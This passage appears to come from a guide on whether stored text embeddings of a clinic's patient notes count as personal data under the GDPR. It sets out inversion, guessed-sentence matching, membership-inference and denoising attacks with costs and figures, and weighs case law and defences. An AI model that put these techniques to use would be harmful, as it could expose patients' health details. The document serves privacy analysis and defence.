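Some sets of vectors may be impossible to align this way. According to *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026), the distances between texts must match in the two models, and the data must have no symmetry. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its shape alone cannot show which way round it should go.

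Jha and colleagues ran a zero-shot inversion method on vectors that vec2vec had translated. Unlike the attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* lists, this combination needs neither the embedding model nor leaked data. The reconstructions are rough. For the most favourable pair of models, a language model judged that 80% of 50 reconstructed company emails revealed something about the original. In one published example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval was reconstructed as a garbled line about an "upcoming expense statement". Keeping the embedding model private would therefore not make the clinic's vectors safe, but on this evidence an attacker would get hints about the notes rather than their wording.

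### Matching a guessed sentence

An attacker who suspects what a note says can embed that guess and look for stored vectors close to it, without reconstructing any text. Nobody can try every possible sentence, but an attacker who knows the patient's name and how receptionists write may need to try only a few thousand.

Suppose a former colleague of Ines Varga obtains a copy of B's store and wants to know whether she is a patient there and why. He writes 7,200 notes in the clinic's style, using her name and every combination of 200 complaints, 12 doctors and three times of day. At 30 tokens each, embedding them with text-embedding-3-small costs less than half a US cent. Comparing the new vectors with the 50,000 stored ones takes 360 million dot products, which a laptop can compute in about a minute. The clinic would not notice, because he is working on his own copy.

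Here are some invented results:

| Guess | Closest record | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Varga, knee swollen after surgery, Dr Holm, mornings | 18204 | 0.91 |
| Ines Varga, shoulder swollen after surgery, Dr Holm, mornings | 18204 | 0.84 |
| Ingrid Berg, knee swollen after surgery, Dr Holm, mornings | 40117 | 0.88 |
| Ines Varga, migraine, Dr Lund, afternoons | 31760 | 0.79 |

Record 18204 looks promising because its score falls when the attacker changes the complaint, and a different record comes first when he changes the name. He could keep adjusting the guess to raise the score, which is roughly what Vec2Text does automatically. Record 31760 probably belongs to another patient with migraine. Every guess has a closest record, even if the clinic holds no data on the person named.

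### What a similarity score can establish

As with Vec2Text's drafts, a similarity of 1 (allowing for rounding) makes an exact match almost certain. An attacker is unlikely to reach that with free text, but could do so much more easily if the clinic fills in a template such as "[name] cancelled the appointment on [date]".

Lower scores have no fixed meaning, because typical scores differ between embedding models. *Embedding Inference Attack* counted how many of the 1,000 passages closest to a question had a similarity of at least 0.75. The average was 999 with e5-large-v2, 37 with GTR-base and 12 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. An attacker would therefore learn almost nothing from a score of 0.75 with e5-large-v2, but would learn something from the same score with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. To interpret a score, an attacker has to compare it with the scores of other notes and other guesses embedded with the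 same model.

A draft can also score highly and still contain a wrong detail, as the second draft of the sentence about Nabo Gass did. In a clinic, the wrong detail might be the patient's surname.

False matches are also more likely in a large store. Suppose the former colleague sets a threshold that only one unrelated note in 10,000 would pass. Among 50,000 notes, he should expect about five false matches. If Ms Varga has one note and his guess has an 80% chance of finding it, he should expect 0.8 true matches. The chance that any given match is hers is then about 0.8 / 5.8, or 14%. If he isn't sure that she is a patient, the chance is lower.

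She may still be a patient even if he finds no close match. The receptionist may have misspelt her name or recorded a complaint he did not think of.

### Predicting a diagnosis

An attacker with no particular person in mind can still learn what each vector is about. The simplest method is to embed a list of labels, such as the names of diseases, and see which lie closest to each stored vector.

Jha and colleagues compared the vectors of 8,192 hospital records with those of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the same model produced both sets of vectors, at least one of the ten nearest descriptions was correct for 76% to 100% of the records, depending on the model. When the vectors from the records came from an unknown model with a different architecture, the rate was 9% to 36% if they were translated first and 3% to 20% if they were not.

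Counting one correct label in ten as a success is a lenient standard, especially since a hospital record can list several diseases. The method did much worse on tweets, where it had one attempt to pick the topic from a list of 19 and succeeded only 24% to 34% of the time, even with the right model. It also always returns the nearest label, so it would assign a disease even to the entry about the parking permit.

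Research group C's clustering is similar, though its purpose is legitimate. If C labelled the clusters, it would have sorted the notes into subjects such as pregnancy or cancer without recovering any of their text. It would not yet know which patient each note was about, but a successful name match would link a patient to a cluster.

Even if the vectors were encrypted, database host B could still learn something, because it sees which records each search returns. Records that often appear in the same results probably concern the same subject. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) describes two attacks that use this pattern, along with some outside knowledge about the data, to infer the subjects of records and searches. The attacks worked in experiments on four datasets.

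### Testing whether a known text is in the store

An attacker who already has a text may try to find out whether the store contains it, which security researchers call membership inference. For example, finding a leaked hospital referral letter in an addiction clinic's store would suggest that the person referred had been a patient there. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the attacker sees only a chatbot's answers and looks for signs, such as the chatbot's confidence, that the text is in its database.

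Someone with a copy of the vectors can test whether a particular text is among them by embedding it with the same model and looking for a vector with a similarity of about 1. A match is strong evidence that the text is there, but the lack of one proves little, because the operator may have split the document into chunks at different points or cleaned the text before embedding it, and either would change the vectors.

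An organisation might try to prevent this by applying a secret rotation to all its vectors. The rotation preserves the similarities between them, so search still works, but a freshly embedded text no longer matches its stored vector. *SHARD* (2026) describes an attack on this defence by someone who knows some of the texts behind the rotated vectors. The attacker uses the known texts to work out the rotation, then compares the other vectors with a public or leaked collection. Where that collection overlapped with the private one, the attack found the exact paragraph behind a vector.

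## Deciding for whom stored embeddings are personal data

The GDPR governs the clinic's vectors only if they are personal data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the holder asks whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data are anonymous. The answer can depend on who holds the data, so the clinic, its suppliers, the researchers and the thief each need a separate assessment.

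The EDPB adopted the guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, so anyone relying on their wording should check for a later version. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what the GDPR means. The CJEU judgment closest to the clinic's situation is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *SRB*.

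### Does a vector relate to anyone?

Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The CJEU used this test in *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate who wanted to see his marked exam script. It found that the examiner's comments related to both the candidate and the examiner, whose opinions they expressed.

A medical record relates to the patient by its content. In the EDPB's examples, a car's service record relates to the mechanic by its purpose when an employer uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity, and location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relates to the drivers by its effect, because it also shows when they take their breaks.

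The vector of Ines Varga's note relates to her by content, because the clinic computed it from a description of her knee and her operation. This link need not be obvious from the vector's 1,536 numbers. The EDPB gives the example of statistics about groups, from which special techniques can sometimes extract facts about one member. The case for a vector is stronger, because it comes from one note about one patient. Jha and colleagues could often pick out a correct disease for a hospital record from its vector alone.

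The same vector relates to Dr Holm and to Ms Varga's daughter, because the note mentions them both. If the receptionist had added "seems to be exaggerating", the vector would relate to the receptionist too. In *SRB*, the CJEU held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it.

For texts about people, then, this question is usually easy. The holders differ in whether they can identify the person.

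### Which ways of identifying someone count

The test of "means reasonably likely to be used" comes from Recital 26, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble. The CJEU has held that a means does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, even if it is not zero. The risk may be insignificant either because the law prohibits identification or because identification is impossible in practice, for example when it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

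Data can be personal for an organization even when someone else holds the information needed to identify the person. In *Breyer* (2016), German federal websites had logged visitors' temporary internet addresses, which only the visitors' internet providers could match to subscribers. The CJEU held that the addresses could still be personal data for the website operator because it had legal ways to obtain the providers' information.

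*Scania* (2023) concerned vehicle data, including the number that identifies each car. The CJEU held that data that is not personal in itself can become personal when its holder makes it available to others who can reasonably identify someone from it. It is then personal for those recipients and, indirectly, for the holder who supplied it.

*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release that described a person without naming them. The judges asked whether its readers could reasonably identify the person, for instance by combining the release with information from the internet. The EDPB points out that those readers included investigative journalists, who are better at this than most people.

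For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. Several people on a street may be wearing black suits and several walking dogs, but perhaps only one is doing both. Similarly, "knee surgery, Dr Holm, mornings only, daughter takes the calls" might fit only one patient at the clinic. An attack that recovered those details but not the name could still identify Ms Varga to a neighbour.

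### The Banco Popular comments

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, handled the resolution of Banco Popular Español in 2017. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. They had to submit proof of identity to take part, but the SRB kept it from the staff who read the comments. 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments.

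The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for the SRB in the bank's case. Each comment had a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Deloitte was in a similar position to database host B, which holds items under random numbers without a list matching them to people, except that Deloitte could read the comments.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, received five complaints that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found for the complainants. In court he argued, with the EDPB's support, that pseudonymised data is personal data simply because the identifying information exists somewhere. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands, so it did not need to mention the firm.

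The CJEU accepted neither argument. It held that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". The data can be anonymous for a recipient such as Deloitte if the recipient cannot undo the protective measures and those measures actually stop it from linking the data to people in other ways, such as cross-checking with other information. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

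The SRB still lost on its duty to inform. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who everyone was, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could identify them later. By the same reasoning, if the clinic plans to share vectors with researchers, it has to tell patients about those recipients when it collects their data, even if the vectors will be anonymous to the researchers.

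The judgment concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, and the CJEU interprets the two definitions alike.

The CJEU left open two points that matter for embeddings. It did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified the authors. It also did not rule on the EDPS's argument that, since Deloitte was working under a contract with the SRB, he did not have to examine fully what Deloitte could do. The court has therefore still not decided whether a contractor can hold anonymous data while its client holds the key.

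### How the EDPB would judge a recipient

In its draft, the EDPB treats a contractor that handles data on a controller's behalf as being in the controller's position, so whatever is personal data for the controller is also personal data for the contractor. Otherwise, the EDPB reasons, controllers could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. In its example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency as well.

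An independent recipient is different because its own position counts. In the EDPB's example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to a research institute that decides for itself what to do with them. The extracts do not identify anyone by themselves, but the EDPB does not say whether they are anonymous for the institute.

When the EDPB assesses whether an independent recipient could re-identify people, it considers the help the recipient could get from others. If a business partner lacks the skill but could hire someone who has it, the technique counts as one of the partner's own means. This matters for embedding inversion, which requires some knowledge of machine learning but only equipment that a recipient could rent.

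Following *Scania* and *SRB*, the EDPB also treats data as personal if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it on and it "cannot be ruled out" that the next recipient can identify someone. This standard is hard to meet for anyone who wants to publish vectors.

The EDPB gives little weight to a recipient's lack of interest in who the people are. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and a recipient may identify someone by accident or because an authority requires it. The value of the identified data to the recipient does matter, because a large enough benefit can justify a large effort to identify people.

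A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a prohibition by law, because the parties can change or ignore it. The contract can support technical measures, but the EDPB wants to see that the client can check and enforce it.

Whether embeddings are personal data can also change while the embeddings stay the same. In three years, embedding inversion went from recovering unordered words to recovering whole passages. If re-identification becomes more than insignificantly likely, data that was anonymous becomes personal again, and the controller is accountable for what it does with the data from then on. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment and expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper. Reassessment will not help much if the vectors are already online, because nobody can recall the copies.

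### Criminals and well-secured data

The draft is less clear about criminals. In one passage, the EDPB includes rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals among the people whose abilities may be relevant. In another, it states that when appropriate security protects the data, only authorised users are reasonably likely to have access. Taken literally, the second passage would exclude criminals from the assessment of any database with appropriate security.

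The two passages can mostly be reconciled. The list names candidates, though according to a footnote, not all of them need to be considered in every case. Security then helps determine which of them could get hold of the data. The EDPB normally assumes that people obey the law, but drops the assumption if there is evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak protection or earlier break-ins in comparable situations. In one of its examples, a media company has to count hackers among the candidates because its network security is going out of date and its sector has had several past incidents.

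In a second example, a research institute has state-of-the-art security, so the passage on authorised users suggests that it could leave hackers out of its assessment. The EDPB has it include them anyway "out of caution", because data kept for a long time may leak. The institute still leaves out the patients' friends and relatives, who would be very unlikely to come across the leaked table. They are the people who would know that a particular patient was in the table, and nobody can match a row to a name without knowing that.

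The example is the better guide for anyone storing vectors. Good security makes a leak less likely in any given year, but the clinic may keep its vectors for decades. Leaving out friends and relatives would also help the clinic less than the institute. A thief needs outside knowledge to use the institute's table because it contains no names, but a stranger can recover the names in the clinic's notes from the vectors.

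The conflict between the two passages changes little for the clinic and its contractors, because the vectors are personal data for them either way. It matters to a holder such as group C if C could not identify anyone by its own means. Under the research institute's approach, C would then also have to consider whether someone who broke into its systems could identify people. *Scania* does not clearly require this, because a holder whose data is stolen has not made it available to anyone in the ordinary sense.

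### A Bavarian authority on vectors

The Bavarian data-protection commissioner (BayLfD), who advises the state's public bodies, addresses embeddings in *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short guide to connecting a language model to an organisation's documents. The guide is undated but refers to the office's guidance of March 2026. According to the guide, embedding documents that contain personal data is itself processing of that data, and the resulting vectors "regularly" remain personal data because similarity search allows conclusions about the underlying content.

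That reason would hold even if embedding inversion always failed, because a search for "post-operative complications" would still pick out Ms Varga's vector. The guide also tells public bodies to prevent attacks on the vector database and reconstruction from it.

But similarity search mainly shows that a vector relates to something, not that every holder can find out whom it concerns. A stranger may learn from a match that record 18204 concerns a knee operation without learning whose. The BayLfD does not discuss from whose position identifiability should be judged. It is writing for public bodies that run such systems and normally have the documents as well as the vectors, and for them its conclusion is clearly right. "Regularly" also leaves room for exceptions. Quoting the sentence as a ruling on an outside researcher who has only vectors would be a mistake.

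The guidance that Germany's authorities issued jointly in 2025 does not contradict this, since it leaves open whether vectors without text are personal data.

### The clinic's vectors, holder by holder

| Holder | Whose position counts | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The clinic's | Yes |
| Embedding provider A | The clinic's | Yes |
| Database host B | The clinic's, according to the EDPB | Yes |
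| Research group C | C's own | Probably |
| Thief who copies B's store | The thief's own | Very probably |

The clinic can look up the note behind any record number, so it can connect a vector to a patient without inverting the vector. The vectors are also health data. Deleting the notes and the list would not quickly stop the vectors from being personal data for the clinic, because its staff know who the patients are and could test their names against the vectors.

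Provider A works on the clinic's behalf and receives the notes in readable form, including names. If A decided to use the notes to train its own models, it would become a controller for that use. Whether the data were personal would then be judged from A's position, and they still would be, because A would have the names.

Host B has only vectors and random record numbers. On the EDPB's reading, these are still personal data in B's hands, because B stores them for the clinic, which can identify the patients. The CJEU might disagree and judge contractors by their own ability to identify people. Even then, B would probably hold personal data, because it could train an inverter and run a quick search over all 50,000 notes for less than $1,000. Its contract with the clinic may forbid this, but a contractual ban would not amount to a prohibition by law.

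Group C is the most difficult case. It resembles Deloitte because it is an independent recipient without the list of patients, and its lawyers would probably cite *SRB*. But the measures in *SRB* worked by separating the comments from the names. The clinic has removed the record numbers, but it embedded text that contained the names. Its measures therefore probably fail the CJEU's second condition, that they must actually prevent the recipient from linking the data to people.

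Even at the lowest rate in the published experiments, an attacker would recover about 2,400 complete notes, and C needs far fewer. In the EDPB's view, a technique can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset. If a dataset contains anonymous and personal data and the holder does not treat them separately, the GDPR applies to all of it.

The result also has to be reliable enough to act on. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone correctly infers one employee's salary from a dataset but cannot tell which employee's, so the technique does not count. Embedding inversion largely avoids this problem, because C could tell from a similarity of 1 which notes it had recovered correctly.

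C could reasonably point out that none of the experiments used appointment notes and that no court has ruled on embedding inversion. It could also argue that recovering the notes would take a deliberate attack, which wouldn't happen during a clustering study. That is true of training an inverter, but typing a patient's name into a search tool to see which cluster comes up takes no special effort, and C might do it while checking its results. A match is less certain than a recovered note, but it could still connect someone C knows with a pregnancy or an addiction.

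C might add that the law forbids it to identify the patients, and a specific ban could help its case. The Commission's draft reform of the GDPR gives the example of the duties that the EU's health data regulation places on users of such data. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) reproduces that draft with member states' comments. Because C received its copy directly from the clinic, it would have to show that a ban of this kind applied to it.

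The GDPR's general rules are a weaker answer. They require C to have a legal basis for recovering patients' names. But if that requirement made the vectors anonymous, any holder without a legal basis could claim that its data was anonymous, and the regulation would apply only to organisations that already complied with it.

C should therefore treat the vectors as personal data. It is then a controller and needs its own legal basis and an exception to the ban on processing health data. The clinic needs a legal basis for sharing the vectors whether or not they are personal data for C, because they are personal data for the clinic.

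Different facts could change the answer for C. If the clinic had embedded only "knee still swollen after surgery, mornings only", with no names, C might recover every word and still not know who the patient was, much as Deloitte could read comments without knowing who wrote them. Some notes with unusual combinations of details might still identify people. A private embedding model would also make identification harder, since attacks on vectors alone have so far produced rough hints more often than names. The clinic could also alter the vectors before sharing them, but it would have to test whether that worked, using the EDPB's three technical criteria.

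Publication would remove most of these advantages. If C put the vectors online so that others could check its study, the former colleague who wants to know about Ms Varga could download them. Under *Scania*, the vectors would then be personal data for him if he could reasonably identify her. In that case, they would indirectly be personal data for C too, even if C could not identify her itself.

The thief already has the vectors, so B's security no longer protects them. He is not bound by a contract and has shown that the law does not stop him. He can use the same tools as C and may have a reason to spend much more on them. The main uncertainty is the technical question of how many of the clinic's notes the attack would recover. The clinic should act on the leak without waiting for that answer, because the vectors were already personal data for the clinic before he stole them.

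### A text that concerns nobody

Suppose the clinic's diary also contains the entry "Fire alarm test, Tuesday at ten". Its vector is not personal data for anyone, because the entry does not relate to a person. For the same reason, a manufacturer that embeds only its product manuals can usually treat the stored vectors as outside the GDPR. Its users' searches may still contain personal data, such as a customer's name.

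Texts that relate to no one can be harder to find than expected. The BayLfD warns that Word and PDF files regularly contain the author's name in their metadata, whatever the document is about. If the software copies that name into the text before embedding it, or stores it next to the vector, even a manual's vector comes with personal data. A memo that criticises new parking rules also relates to the employee whose opinion it expresses.

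Text can also relate to a person because of how it is used. The entry "Scanner not in use, 12:00 to 12:50" describes a machine. But if a manager collects a month of such entries to see how long the technician takes for lunch, that purpose makes them relate to the technician, just as a car's service record can relate to a mechanic.

If the clinic stores the fire alarm entry among 50,000 patient notes, separating it would achieve little. The EDPB would have the clinic treat the whole store as containing personal data unless it handles the two kinds of entry separately.

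### The proposal to change the definition

The answer for group C could change if the EU rewrites the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, whether data is personal would then depend on whether a specific organisation can identify someone with the means it is itself likely to use. The Commission presented this as a way of writing *SRB* into the regulation.

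The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion that the text would narrow the concept of personal data further than the CJEU had done and might encourage controllers to look for loopholes. The worry is understandable for embeddings, because if only the holder's own abilities counted, it would be harder to account for what a later recipient could do. An organisation with no machine-learning staff might then claim that its vectors were anonymous and pass them to one that could invert them.

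The change would not have affected the clinic or provider A, since both can read the notes. The vectors might still have been personal data for group C, because C could hire someone to invert them, but C would have had more room to argue that they were not.

The member states resisted the new definition early. A leaked draft dated 20 February 2026 had already removed it, according to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. In October the Council, which represents the member states, announced a position that also leaves out the definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported. For group C, the definition may matter less than how the Council's text on pseudonymisation would treat a vector with its record number removed.

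The European Parliament is less predictable. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. According to Tar (2026), in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, members presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 and left the negotiation of amendments until after the summer. By 12 October, they had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy. The campaign group noyb, which opposes much of the package, counted and graded them in its *Ranking* (2026) and reports that some would limit the scope of privacy protection.

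When White reported on the Council's position on 22 October, Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, and final negotiations between the institutions could not start until it did. The existing definition still applies unless they agree to change it, so an organisation that stores vectors today has to assess them under *SRB* and earlier case law.

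## Trying to make embeddings anonymous and testing the result

Group C should treat its copy of the clinic's vectors as personal data, largely because the clinic embedded the notes with the patients' names in them. The clinic could try to make the vectors anonymous by editing the notes before embedding them, or by altering the vectors before sharing them. It is hard to alter the vectors in a way that stops an attacker but still lets C study them, because both rely on similar notes having similar vectors.

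### Removing names before embedding

Software can find names and phone numbers in a note and replace them with general labels before the clinic embeds it. Ms Varga's note would become "[Patient], knee still swollen after surgery, asks for [doctor], mornings only, call [relative] to confirm." No attack can extract her name from the new vector because the name wasn't used to compute it, a certainty that changing a vector afterwards never gives.

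The clinic would have to embed all its notes again, because it can't reliably remove a name from an existing vector. This would cost about three US cents for the whole collection. A search for "Varga" would no longer find her notes, but the clinic can use an ordinary keyword search on its own machines for that. C does not need names to study how requests cluster.

Redaction software that catches 99% of patients' names would still leave names in about 500 of the 50,000 notes. It can also miss the misspellings, nicknames and phrases like "the baker's wife" that receptionists write. Even if it caught every mention of Ms Varga's name, replacing them all with the same label, such as "Patient 4711", would let an attacker who recovered the label gather all her notes together.

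The medical details also remain. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) ran Vec2Text on the vectors of hospital notes and recovered the patient's sex in 88% of cases, diseases in 70% and symptoms in 83%. Such details could still identify Ms Varga to a neighbour.

### Adding noise

The best-known way to alter a vector is to add a small random number to each of its entries. Morris and colleagues drew these numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation λ, the noise level:

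φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε, where each entry of ε is drawn from N(0, 1)

Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base with ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality by NDCG@10, which rises towards 1 as relevant documents move up the first ten results. They scored reconstructions by BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many short runs of words the reconstruction shares with the original.

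| Noise level | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

According to the paper's appendix, a noise level of 0.01 lowered search quality by 2% and cut BLEU to 13% of its earlier value, while at 0.1 search collapsed. The appendix also shows that a level of 0.001 left search unharmed and lowered BLEU by 10%, but the main text gives that level as 0.1. An engineer who copied 0.1 from the main text would end up with a database that was useless for search.

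Adding noise of 0.01 to each entry disrupts Vec2Text much more than search because the vectors have so many entries. Each of the clinic's vectors has 1,536 entries and length 1, so the noise moves it by about 0.01 × √1536 = 0.39, which is large relative to its length. But a search measures the vector only in the direction of the query, where the noise is typically about 0.01. Vec2Text's corrector works from the difference between two whole vectors, so all of the noise affects it.

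Testing a guessed sentence is a form of search, so if search still works after noise is added, this attack does too. Suppose the former colleague has two candidate notes, one of them exactly right, and the cosine between their clean vectors is 0.99. Before noise, the right one scores 0.01 higher. The noise changes that gap by about 0.01 × √(2 − 2 × 0.99) = 0.0014, so the wrong candidate would outscore the right one less than once in a trillion tries. The attacker does become less certain that a match is exact, because an exact match now scores about 0.93 instead of 1 and looks much like a near miss.

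### Attackers who prepare for the noise

Morris and colleagues trained Vec2Text on clean vectors and warned that training it on noisy ones might help it recover text despite the noise. Seputis and colleagues repeated the noise test on five of the datasets but used the same published attack models, so their work does not show whether such training would help.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which introduced ZSinvert, reports that the method works about as well at noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01 as without noise, and concludes that noise is no defence as long as the vectors remain useful for search. However, when Wang, Cui and colleagues ran ZSinvert on noisy GTR-base vectors in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), its output had a BLEU score of about 1 out of 100, despite a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. ZSinvert seems to recover roughly the subject of the text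 but not its wording.

Wang and colleagues' own attack cleans the vector first. They put a denoiser, a small network h, in front of Vec2Text to estimate the clean vector from the noisy vector y. Normally one would train such a network on pairs of noisy and clean vectors. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who never sees a clean one, so they used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula whose average equals the denoiser's true average error:

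|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here σ is the noise level and d is the number of entries in the vector. The first term grows as the network moves the vector further from where it started. The divergence, div h(y), measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input, so the second term penalises a network that copies the noise. A network that returned y unchanged would score dσ², which is the error from the noise left in y.

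Wang and colleagues then trained the inverter on denoised vectors, tuned the two networks together, and had the corrector compare denoised drafts with the denoised target. The table shows their results for GTR-base on texts of up to 32 tokens; BLEU and token F1 are out of 100.

| Attack | Vectors | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | Clean | 63 | 87 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | Noise of 0.01 | 13 | 50 |
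| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | Noise of 0.01 | 19 | 58 |
| Denoising attack | Noise of 0.01 | 49 | 77 |

Training Vec2Text on noisy vectors helped the attack only a little, while denoising recovered 78% of the BLEU score the attack reached without noise. Denoising did equally well on medical exam questions, a subject outside its training data. Doubling the noise from 0.01, the level used in training, to 0.02 lowered BLEU to 40. The study did not count exact matches or names, so it cannot show how many of the clinic's patients the noise would protect.

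Group C would be in a stronger position than this attacker. Wang and colleagues assumed that the embedding service adds noise to everything it returns. If the clinic instead adds the noise after receiving clean vectors from provider A, C can buy clean vectors from the same model, add its own noise, and train a denoiser on the pairs. C can estimate the noise level from the lengths of the noisy vectors, because clean vectors all have the same length and noise increases it by a predictable amount.

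The clinic would also have to avoid adding fresh noise to each new copy. If C received a copy with new noise every month for a year, it could average the twelve versions of each vector and reduce the noise from 0.01 to about 0.003.

The language of the notes may also matter. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which noise protected the vectors of multilingual models less well than those of single-language models.

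### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from a randomised output, whatever attack they use. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more protection. If ε is 0.1, any released vector is at most about 1.1 times as likely to come from one note as from another, so it reveals almost nothing. It is also useless for search, because a note about a swollen knee and one about a parking permit would be nearly impossible to tell apart by their vectors. Researchers therefore often use a weaker version, which replaces ε with ε × d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two inputs. This version requires only similar texts to be hard to tell apart.

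How much this weaker version guarantees depends on ε and the distance between the vectors. Suppose ε is 10 and two notes differ only in the surname, with vectors whose cosine is 0.95. Their distance is 0.32, so the limit is e^3.2, or about 24. An attacker who started with even odds between the two surnames could end up 96% sure. For two unrelated notes with a cosine of 0, the limit is about 1.4 million. A supplier's statement that its embeddings are "differentially private" therefore means little without ε and the distance measure.

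Tsai and colleagues developed SPARSE, a method that adds more noise to the vector entries most affected by a concept the data owner wants to protect, such as diseases. It learns which entries these are by comparing the vectors of sentences with and without words for that concept. They compared SPARSE with noise spread evenly over all entries. The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered details from hospital notes at ε = 10.

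| Detail | No noise | Even noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58% | 32% | 29% |
| Sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% | 18% |
| Symptom | 83% | 38% | 29% |

Search quality fell much more than in Morris and colleagues' test at a noise level of 0.01. On a set of financial questions, SPARSE at ε = 10 cut the recovery of sensitive words from 77% to 32%, but it also lowered search quality from 33.6 to 23.5 out of 100. At ε = 20, search quality fell by only 3%, but the attack still recovered 53% of the sensitive words.

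The 28% for sex also shows how much these figures depend on the attack. It is the share of one program's reconstructions that contained the right word. Someone guessing between male and female would be right about half the time, so 28% cannot be the upper limit on what an attacker could learn.

The noise weakened simpler attacks less. On a set of everyday sentences, Vec2Text recovered 60% of the sensitive words without noise and 19% with SPARSE noise at ε = 10. Song and Raghunathan's older method, which predicts words but not their order, recovered 53% without noise and 30% with it. Tsai and colleagues did not test a denoising attack like the one Wang and colleagues published later that year.

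SPARSE also does little to protect information unrelated to what the owner names. When Tsai and colleagues protected particular weekdays, the attack recovered those words 76% less often, similar words 46% less often and unrelated words 12% less often. A clinic that protected diseases but overlooked "call her daughter's number" would leave that phrase largely exposed.

Values of ε are not transferable between systems. Taken literally, the formula for even noise adds a random vector with an average length of 768/ε, or 77 at ε = 10, to a GTR-base vector of length about 1. Search would not work with that much noise, so the published scores imply that the noise was scaled differently. The clinic would have to work out ε for its own vectors.

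### Rounding the numbers

Quantisation means storing each entry with fewer bits, which database operators do to save memory. The clinic's 300 megabytes of vectors, stored at four bytes per entry, shrink to 77 at one byte per entry and to under 10 at one bit, which keeps only the plus or minus sign. Seputis and colleagues tested quantisation as a defence and found that it reduces what Vec2Text recovers and is simpler to apply than noise. They again used the published attack models, so the result applies only to attackers who have not adapted their models to rounded vectors.

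Rounding each entry to one byte changes the vector very little. If the entries lie between −0.1 and 0.1, one byte divides that range into steps of about 0.0008, and the typical rounding error is about 0.0002. That is well below the noise level of 0.001, at which Vec2Text kept 90% of its BLEU score.

Keeping only the sign of each entry changes a vector more than adding noise of 0.01 does. If the entries follow a bell curve, the cosine between the original vector and the rounded one is about 0.80. But the signs still hold 1,536 bits per note, about three times what it takes to encode 30 tokens.

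Rounding also lacks the randomness that makes noise awkward for an attacker. The same text always gives the same rounded vector, so the attacker can confirm an exact match as easily as before by rounding the vector of each guess in the same way and looking for an identical one. Rounding's effect on search quality varies with the embedding model, and the clinic can measure it by running the same searches on the full and the rounded store.

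### Secret transformations

A clinic might instead change all its vectors using a secret rule that keeps search working. The weakest such rule multiplies every vector by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector back to length 1.

A secret rotation does not reduce search quality and is harder to undo, though someone who knows some of the texts can work out the rotation. The attack by Chen and colleagues would need no extra step, because the matrix it fits to leaked pairs would include the reverse rotation. They tested linear transformations and noise against their attack and found no effective defence.

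C might not need leaked pairs if it can write or obtain notes similar enough to the clinic's. Dar's mini-vec2vec aligns embeddings from two different models without pairs, and undoing a rotation of one known model's embeddings should be easier.

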